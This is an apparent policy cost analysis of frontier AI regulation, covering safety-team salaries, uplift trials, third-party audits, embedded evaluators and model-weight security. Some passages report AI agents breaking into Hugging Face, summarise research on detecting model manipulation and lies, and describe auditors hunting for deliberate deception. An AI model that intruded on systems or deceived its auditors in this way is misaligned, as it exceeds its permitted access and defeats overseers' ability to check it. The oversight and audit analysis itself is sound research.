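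Salary figures leave out stock, which makes up most of what Anthropic spends on each employee. The company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in its latest quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, which is equivalent to $1.29 million per employee a year. About $1.1 billion of the quarterly total was stock. The rest, which covers pay, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $461,000 per employee a year.

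Both averages are somewhat low because they divide by headcount at the end of the quarter, and Anthropic was growing fast. It had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

The stock figure will also rise, because Anthropic has granted shares that it will start to record as an expense only once it is a public company, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The company expects to recognize $23.7 billion of this expense over a weighted average of 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that would be about $11.3 billion a year, or more than $2 million for each current employee.

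Whether to count employees' stock grants as a compliance cost depends on the purpose of the estimate. The grants use no cash, so they don't limit how many testers a company can afford this year. But they reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company, and a developer that offered only a salary would struggle to hire the same people.

### The cost of 10, 50 or 150 people

Developers seldom disclose the size of their safety teams. Anthropic's cyber posting calls the Frontier Red Team "small" without giving a number. The cost of a hypothetical team is:

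**Yearly team cost = employees × average salary × (1 + overhead rate)**

Each employee costs about $498,000, based on the average posted salary of $383,000 plus an assumed 30 percent for benefits, payroll taxes, office space and equipment. This is close to the $461,000 from Anthropic's accounts, which exclude office space. Stock at Anthropic's current average adds about $830,000 per employee.

| Full-time employees | Salaries and overheads | With stock | Cash cost as a share of $333 million in AI spending | Cash cost as a share of $3.3 billion |
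|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.0 million | $13.3 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 50 | $24.9 million | $66.4 million | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| 150 | $74.7 million | $199 million | 22% | 2.2% |

The last two columns use the yearly AI spending of companies at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large and very large tiers. A team of 150 would cost more than a fifth of the smaller company's AI budget but make up less than 3 percent of Anthropic's workforce.

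Team size affects the cost more than the choice of posts does. A team of 50 would cost $19.5 million in cash if every employee earned the bottom of the posted range, and $30.3 million if every employee earned the top. Even the smallest team costs far more than the five people The Future Society assumed would work on each model for a few months, because its members work all year and earn more.

Running the previous section's hypothetical test program four times a year would cost $9.6 million to $96 million at retail prices, so staff could cost more or less than computing. At Anthropic's estimated internal prices, the same tests would cost $1.4 million to $14 million, and a team of 50 would cost more than even the higher figure.

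These salary figures apply when a single company hires a few more people. If a rule made every developer hire biosecurity and cyber experts at once, salaries could rise, because training new specialists takes years.

### Government testers as a comparison

The UK's AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million ($88 million at about $1.33 to the pound) for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million ($80 million) for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread evenly over those four years, this would raise the yearly budget to £90 million.

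The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Rep. Obernolte told a House hearing that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

Published comparisons of CAISI and its British counterpart differ because they use different budget figures. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Its figure for CAISI's budget, about $15 million, includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the British budget at about eight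 times CAISI's.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Dividing its total appropriations for three fiscal years, $30 million, by 40 gives $750,000 per evaluation. AISI has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT, and because its budget is larger, its cost per model would be several times higher. Neither figure is what a developer could expect to pay for a test.

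A public body's budget overstates the cost of testing in some ways, because it also covers other work. AISI funds more than £15 million in outside research, and it also studies subjects such as how AI affects society. CAISI also works on technical standards. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, partly to oversee private auditors, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

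In other ways the budget understates what similar work would cost a company. On top of its £66 million, AISI has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, and companies give both AISI and CAISI access to unreleased models. Government pay is also lower than private-sector pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House hearing that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

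Public bodies and developers differ most in the work they do. A public body tests finished or nearly finished models from many companies, so it can use the same tests and experts for all of them. A developer tests only its own models, but does so repeatedly during development, then has to fix the problems, write the reports and watch for misuse after release. AISI's budget shows what a permanent staff of over 100 evaluators can cost, but a developer could need fewer people for testing and more to act on the results.

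### A trial with 153 people

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who can use the model with people who cannot. It is among the most labor-intensive tests because the participants do the task themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, an organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

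Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. To limit the danger, the researchers substituted a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate.

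Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

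Hong and colleagues give no budget, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At a hypothetical $25 an hour, their pay would be about $566,000 before bonuses. If each of the ten authors at Active Site spent six months on the trial, at an assumed $150,000 a year with overheads, their time would add $750,000. The total of about $1.3 million excludes the laboratory, its supplies and the outside staff who kept the assessment independent.

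A conclusive trial would cost more. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 440 people in each group, by a standard sample-size formula, and paying them for the same number of sessions would cost about $3.3 million.

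The trial also took too long to guide a release decision. Participants finished in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running. A developer could run such a trial every year or two, but not for every model, to check whether its cheaper computer-based tests predict what people can do. Developers can also share the expense. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers support.

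Studies without a laboratory need fewer people and less equipment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds for longer coding tasks. Such a study can show whether a model helps a beginner plan, but not whether the beginner can carry out the plan in a laboratory.

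### Would the team exist without a rule?

Much of this work is already in the baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their safety frameworks in 2023, before any of the frontier laws. The 2026 job postings are weaker evidence of voluntary work. California's SB 53 was already in force when the companies published them, so the postings don't show how many people the companies would employ if that law were repealed.

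Some of the work also has a commercial purpose. Anthropic's red-team engineer looks for payment fraud and fake accounts as well as dangers specific to advanced AI. Any company with millions of customers would pay someone to look for fraud and fake accounts, so counting the whole salary as a cost of frontier rules would overstate that cost.

Developers have accepted costs larger than these salaries without a federal rule. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. A company willing to delay training for that reason seems unlikely to dismiss 50 testers to save $25 million a year. If it would keep the team anyway, the rule adds no staff cost beyond the hours spent on new paperwork.

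But a voluntary team depends on managers who must also keep up with competitors. Anthropic tells applicants for the program manager post that they need sound judgment when "launch timelines and safety obligations collide". Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities, yet the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will adopt other measures to pace development only if the whole industry does.

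This evidence is indirect, because launching a model sooner is different from cutting the team that tests it. Anthropic can easily afford to keep that team. Cuts are more likely at a company that is short of money or far behind its rivals. Even without cuts, a safety team has less time for each model if the company releases twice as many models and doesn't add safety staff.

A baseline can include this risk by using the team size expected without the rule. Suppose a rule effectively requires 50 people and the company already employs 50. Measured against current headcount, the rule costs nothing. But if there is a one-in-four chance that competition would otherwise lead the company to halve the team, the expected cut is 6.25 people, and the rule's expected cost is about $3.1 million a year. That figure averages a three-in-four chance of no cost and a one-in-four chance of a $12.5 million annual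 cost.

The cost is higher for developers with smaller safety teams. A company with ten safety employees would pay about $20 million a year in cash to expand to 50. Even if five developers each had to build a team of 50 from nothing, the total would be about $125 million, below the CBO's $214 million threshold.

The FRONTIER Act might not prevent such cuts. A large developer could drop expert red-teaming from its framework, publish its reasons and then cut the red team without breaking the law. At a very large developer, the independent verification organization could object. For other large developers, much depends on whether the Under Secretary's minimum requirements cover the kinds of testing that need specialist staff.

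## Scope and price of third-party audits

An outside assessor may check whether a frontier developer kept the promises in its safety framework, test a model independently, or work inside the company for months or years. Laws and news reports often call all of these jobs audits, although the smallest might cost about $250,000 and the largest more than $5 million a year. Few prices are public, so both figures are estimates based on staff days and daily rates.

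### What an outside assessor checks

If a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and requires a senior manager to approve each release, a compliance reviewer would ask for the test records and the signed approval. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit is mainly a compliance review, while its IVO assessment is about adequacy.

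An outside evaluator would instead run its own biology tests on the model, which takes computing power and scientific specialists. The tests show what the model can do, but not whether the manager read the results before approving the release.

An embedded assessor works in the developer's offices with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk directly to staff. In the biology example, they could notice that researchers had made the test easier a month before the official run.

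Homewood and colleagues explain what determines the cost of a compliance review, but they give no prices. Reviewers usually charge for their time, so a review costs more if the evidence is scattered across departments. It also takes up the company's own time, because managers negotiate the terms, employees give interviews and lawyers oversee the release of documents. Some of these costs are the same for a narrow review as for a broad one, which makes reviews relatively expensive for small companies.

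The scope of an audit can vary a lot. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) compares the framework as written with documents such as organization charts. In the most thorough version, the firm brings in AI or security experts, turns each promise into specific checks, and examines internal reports, computer systems and code. Vague promises add work because someone has to decide what they mean before checking whether the company complied.

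### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research.

| Level | Time | Access | Main work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
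| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing and decision records | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, comparing practice with policy | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, internal communications about safety | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
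| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams looking for deliberate deception, including in the hardware | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain, and they give a single figure for the two highest levels. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable but expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily in the necessary tools. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

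A limited audit relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. It can find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, or a safety filter that plainly fails, but not a training run that the company keeps secret. It also covers only one system, so a developer's main product could pass while a riskier model, used only by its own researchers, goes unexamined. At the moderate level, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can reveal careless work or selective reporting of test results, though probably not a well-organized deception.

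The prices are hard to compare because the AAL-1 figure covers one audit of one system, and the findings go out of date quickly. A company that commissioned a limited audit for each of four releases a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million. One moderate audit, which would also cover the company's internal procedures, could cost less.

At the high level, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. If all developers paid into a common fund, their contributions would still be a direct compliance cost. If taxpayers paid, the fee would become a government cost, and the developer would pay only for its own staff time and for providing access.

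### When more testing can replace access

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. An auditor with less access might compensate by running more tests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how well this works.

The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and in each task they varied the auditor's access, data and compute. Access ranged from the audited model's final answers to the intermediate calculations in its inner layers. Data meant the number of questions or transcripts available. Compute meant the size of the auditing network, so it doesn't measure what an auditor would spend on chips.

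The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and let the auditor ask each one between 4 and 100 questions per estimate. The second task used another 1,500 small models. The auditor had to detect manipulation, in which a developer receives a question but reports the model's answer to a different one. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

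For manipulation and lies, the results below are scores on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Final answers only | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Accurate with 100 questions and a large auditor network | Reduced the error by 0.01–0.03 | Reduced the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger networks |
| Detecting manipulation | 0.50, however much data or compute the auditor had | Raised the average score by about 0.19 in total | Little gain beyond about 100 questions per model |
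| Detecting lies | 0.78–0.91, depending on the model | First available inner layer added 0.13 on average | Added about 0.17 without inner layers and 0.06 with them |

An auditor can measure a fairness gap by asking the model more questions, because the gap is a property of the model's answers. This doesn't work for manipulation, because the false answer looks just as plausible as the true one. Goyal and colleagues found no amount of data or compute that helped an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions.

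Lie detection falls between these cases. The auditor scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to inner layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one inner layer. Thirty times as much data therefore didn't quite make up for the missing access, although it did for one of the four models, Mistral. With both the larger data set and the inner layer, the score rose to 0.98.

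The cost of collecting more data depends on whether people have to prepare it. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to decide whether each transcript contains a lie. Labeling 3,000 transcripts would take 500 hours and cost about $188,000 at the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for outside experts. Labeling 100 would take about 17 hours and cost $6,250. In this hypothetical case, a developer that pays for its own audit would add more than $180,000 to the bill and get a slightly worse result by refusing access to one inner layer.

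Even full access does not guarantee that an audit will detect lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, deeper access made the results worse, perhaps because the detector had learned details specific to its training examples. The researchers also knew which answers were false, which real auditors would not. Their scores are a minimum for each set of resources, because a better method might do more with the same access and data. But a rule that limits auditors to a model's outputs could save a developer some inconvenience and still leave it paying for an audit that cannot detect the problem.

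### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail.

OpenAI and the researchers had planned two days at the company's offices, but the researchers spent six days there over three trips, or 18 staff days in total. They had to answer seven agreed questions from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The report came out on August 26, four weeks after the first visit.

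Much of the extra time went into getting complete data. On the first two trips, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which later estimated that these covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third trip, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, and the researchers based all the graphs and most of the analysis in their final report on this larger set. By then, they had spent 12 of their 18 on-site days on the smaller set.

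METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. The researchers could not read all the transcripts, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. At $3,000 a day, the 18 on-site days would have cost $54,000, less than a seventh of the value of the credits. If all three people had worked every weekday for four weeks, their 60 days would have cost $180,000. Adding the credits brings the total to $580,000, near the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a limited audit.

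Providing $400,000 in credits would cost a developer about $60,000 if it spends 15 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, the ratio estimated from Anthropic's accounts. An auditor that bought the same computing would probably charge the developer the full $400,000. Free credits can therefore save the developer money, but they also make the auditor dependent on the developer's cooperation.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

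On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test and red-team models, examine safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

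Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share, at $200 million a year, would pay for about 400 specialists, using the earlier estimate from job postings of $498,000 a year each, including overheads. Anthropic describes the $1 billion as money for building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture's press release describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The money could pay for training, software and research as well as assessments, so it is not a measure of audit fees.

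AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR was negotiating a similar role in which it would fund its own work.

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. At $498,000 each, six people would cost about $3 million a year. METR pays its own staff, so it bears that cost and Anthropic's compliance cost is much lower.

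Anthropic also has a much smaller arrangement with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

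### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that outside evaluators should control their own findings. Yet as recently as October 5 the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets or evaluators could take information to competitors.

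Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by October 8. Under its later agreement with METR, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices.

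These terms affect the price of an audit. After the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers and OpenAI exchanged drafts from August 1 to August 24, with several rounds of comments and redactions. Lawyers and researchers have to do this work even when both sides agree on the findings.

Reuters describes one proposal to have the developer's employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. Two full-time observers for a team of six would cost about $1 million a year. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, five developers that each needed six evaluators would need 30 people in total. Without it, 15 people could cover all five developers if each split their time equally between two companies and half-time evaluators were enough.

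### A price range from staff days

The price of an audit can be estimated from the time it takes:

**Audit cost = auditor days × auditor's daily rate + developer staff days × their daily cost + computing**

The estimates below use $3,000 a day for auditors. This is close to the €3,200 a day for a notified body in the Commission's study, based on €400 an hour and an eight-hour day. A developer's employee costs $2,264 a day, based on $498,000 a year and 220 working days. The table assumes one day of the developer's staff time for every two auditor days. The team sizes and durations are also hypothetical, except for the team of six embedded assessors, which matches the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

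| Job | Team and time | Auditor days | Auditor's fee | Developer's staff | Total before computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review of a framework | 3 people, 4 weeks | 60 | $180,000 | $68,000 | $248,000 |
| Limited audit of one system | 4 people, 6 weeks | 120 | $360,000 | $136,000 | $496,000 |
| Moderate audit of systems and company practices | 6 people, 16 weeks | 480 | $1.44 million | $543,000 | $1.98 million |
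| Embedded assessment | 6 people, one year | 1,320 | $3.96 million | $1.49 million | $5.45 million |

The auditor's fees are consistent with the estimates by Brundage and colleagues for limited and moderate audits. This doesn't confirm either set of figures, since assuming a different team size would change the result. The fees do suggest that $1 million would pay for about 333 auditor days, or four people for 17 weeks.

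Computing costs could change how the smaller jobs rank by price. Adding $400,000, the value of the API credits in the Hugging Face investigation, would raise the cost of the limited audit by 81 percent to $896,000. A compliance review based on documents and staff interviews would need very little computing. The same $400,000 would add only 7 percent to the cost of a year of embedded assessment, although assessors who repeatedly ran large tests could spend far more.

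A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier would pay about 0.07 percent of its $333 million in yearly AI spending for the compliance review. A company at the bottom of the very large tier would also need an IVO. If the IVO's work resembled a year of embedded assessment, the two services together would cost $5.7 million, or 0.17 percent of the company's $3.3 billion in yearly AI spending. Doubling the auditors' daily rate would raise this to $9.8 million, still less than half the $24.9 million cash cost of the hypothetical 50-person safety team.

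The table may underestimate staff time. In it, the developer's own employees account for 27 percent of the cost, but The Future Society expected them to account for 48 percent of the cost of a three-month evaluation. At 48 percent, the limited audit would cost $692,000 before computing instead of $496,000. A company can shorten the auditor's visit by reviewing its own compliance first, as Homewood and colleagues recommend, but that review also takes staff time.

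### The Sarbanes-Oxley comparison

Financial auditing has a much longer price history. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The law requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in financial reports. Larger companies must also pay an auditor to examine those controls. This audit resembles a framework audit because the auditor checks whether the company has the right procedures and follows them.

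Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion after 2004, the first year of these duties. The companies had spent an average of $4.36 million each: $1.30 million on auditors, $1.34 million on their own staff time, and $1.72 million on consultants, software and other purchases. In a survey the previous summer, companies had expected to spend $3.14 million.

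By 2007, the association's average had fallen to about $1.7 million, a drop of 61 percent. The part paid to auditors had fallen by only about 35 percent, to roughly $850,000. Companies had to document and repair their controls only once, but auditors had to test them every year. These declines are approximate because the figures come from different groups of companies. In 2007, regulators replaced the first auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. A 2009 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission found a smaller decline after that change, from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

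The first-year auditor's fee under Sarbanes-Oxley is close to the $1.44 million estimate for a moderate frontier audit. The auditor's share of total spending matters more for a developer's budget, and it was only 30 percent in the first year. If the same were true of a limited frontier audit with a $360,000 fee, the total cost would be $1.2 million, more than twice the estimate in the table. Part of the difference would pay for writing procedures and keeping records, which a frontier developer may already do or may count as documentation.

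The comparison with financial audits is weaker for tests of a model. Accountants had established rules and a large profession before 2002, and a company's accounting controls change slowly. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI audits still lack an accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria, and that findings about an AI system can become outdated within days or weeks. A frontier auditor may therefore be able to reuse less of its earlier work in the second year than a financial auditor could.

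### Will auditors become more expensive?

The main reason to expect higher prices is that few organizations can do the whole audit. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and rate AI evaluation firms such as METR the opposite way. Security firms and law firms also have gaps. A developer can hire two firms together, but it then pays for more complicated contracts and for coordination.

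Auditors also recruit from the same small, highly paid group of specialists as developers do. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, but very few probably know how to test a frontier model for biological risks. Illinois's audit duty, and a federal one if Congress passes it, would increase competition for these specialists.

Independence rules would further reduce the supply of auditors. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to AFP. Such a rule could exclude a consulting firm that also sells a developer's products or advises it on strategy. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These safeguards make audit findings more credible, but waiting periods would delay the hiring of people who have just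 left a developer and may understand its systems best.

Fees might not fully reflect a shortage of auditors. If a law requires more audits than qualified people can perform, auditors may work faster and less carefully at the old price. Brundage and colleagues warn that impossible requirements encourage corner-cutting, and propose that an oversight body track how many audits the industry can carry out at a given quality.

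Standards and repetition should lower costs. With standard contracts, each developer and auditor would not have to negotiate access and publication from scratch. Agreed criteria would let an auditor use the same checks at several companies. A developer that builds a secure room or computer system for its first auditor can reuse it for the next. Software can take over some of the monitoring. Accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues also propose, could make it easier for new firms to enter the market, although the training and examinations would cost money.

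The savings from automation could go toward more thorough audits instead of lower bills. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs but think auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow, which could cancel the savings. In the Hugging Face investigation, an early example, AI agents let three people analyze more material than they could have read in the time available, but the computing cost several times as much as the researchers' on-site time would have at commercial rates.

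In the first years of compulsory auditing, the shortage of specialists will probably affect prices more than any savings will, because training a specialist takes years and the standards don't exist yet. Compliance reviews will probably get cheaper first, since accounting firms already know how to check written procedures and can train more people. Model evaluations and embedded assessments depend on scarcer skills, and assessors have new abilities to test with each generation of models.

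## Engineering requirements and cost of securing model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The developer could not monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy.

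Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorized copy, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design. Most people who work with a model never need the whole file, so the developer can concentrate its defenses on the few systems that hold the weights. If it publishes the weights, it has no reason to guard its own copies.

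Because the FRONTIER Act names no technical standard for security, the cost depends on which attackers a company plans for.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and grouped the defenses into five levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

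| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Commercial security products, multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews | – |
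| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Fewer people with access, restricted software for using the weights, an insider threat program, elite outside red teams | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, staff integrity tests | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

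Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor, so other software on the same computer cannot read it. With independent layers of security, an attacker who breaks through one still faces the others.

SL4 costs much more than SL3 because it has to stop a more capable attacker. RAND estimates that the leading cyber-capable institutions can each carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. For SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A company can't base its security budget on what a single break-in would cost such an attacker, because states reuse their tools and each further attack costs them much less.

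The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defense could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial. A regulator that required SL4 or SL5 would therefore be requiring the most expensive measures, whose value the experts agreed on least. RAND also wrote that its lists were a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard.

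### Where developers stand

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers in May 2025 were finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that a few were starting on SL4. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft standard concentrates on work that has to start years in advance, such as building facilities and influencing chip design. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though this does not mean they endorse all of it or that their companies will pay to implement it.

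New data centers are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Existing standards also leave gaps. For example, developers save checkpoints during long training runs to recover from failures, and each checkpoint is another portable copy of the model. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards do not cover these copies well enough. The U.S. standards agency NIST published a draft analysis of such gaps in summer 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

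RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a more limited kind of secure facility, for running finished models, that a company or government may be able to build today with proven technology. Its software is fixed, few people can enter, and outside connections are limited. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out most of a commercial developer's business.

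### What grows with the number of chips

Some security costs stay nearly the same however large the company's computing fleet becomes, while others rise with every chip it adds:

| Type of cost | One-off | Recurring | Grows with chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and access controls | Set up systems, rewrite code that handles weights | Licenses, updates, testing | Little |
| Dedicated security staff | Recruitment and training | Salaries for monitoring, investigations and incident response | Slowly, mainly with new sites |
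| Secure hardware and confidential computing | Design and integration | Replacement with each chip generation, any lost performance | Yes |
| Rebuilt or isolated data centers | Construction, shielding, separate networks | Guards, inspections, escorts for visitors | Yes, with racks and sites |
| Personnel vetting | First check of each person | Monitoring and renewed checks | No, it grows with the number of people who have access |
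| Slower research | Redesign of working methods | Time spent on approvals and waiting | Partly, when chips sit idle |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of software, access controls and staff. RAND advises companies at SL1 to rely on existing commercial products, because systems they build themselves are more likely to introduce new weaknesses. These measures closely resemble the €30,000 information security system in the European Commission's 2021 study, although a frontier developer has far more to protect.

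Round-the-clock staffing is expensive at the higher security levels. The SL5 draft requires two cleared people to be present in protected areas at all times, which takes 8.4 full-time staff. At the $498,000 per specialist used earlier for safety staff, that would cost $4.2 million a year for one area. The true figure is probably lower because guards and technicians earn less. A larger chip room would not need proportionally more people, but a second site would need its own two people on duty.

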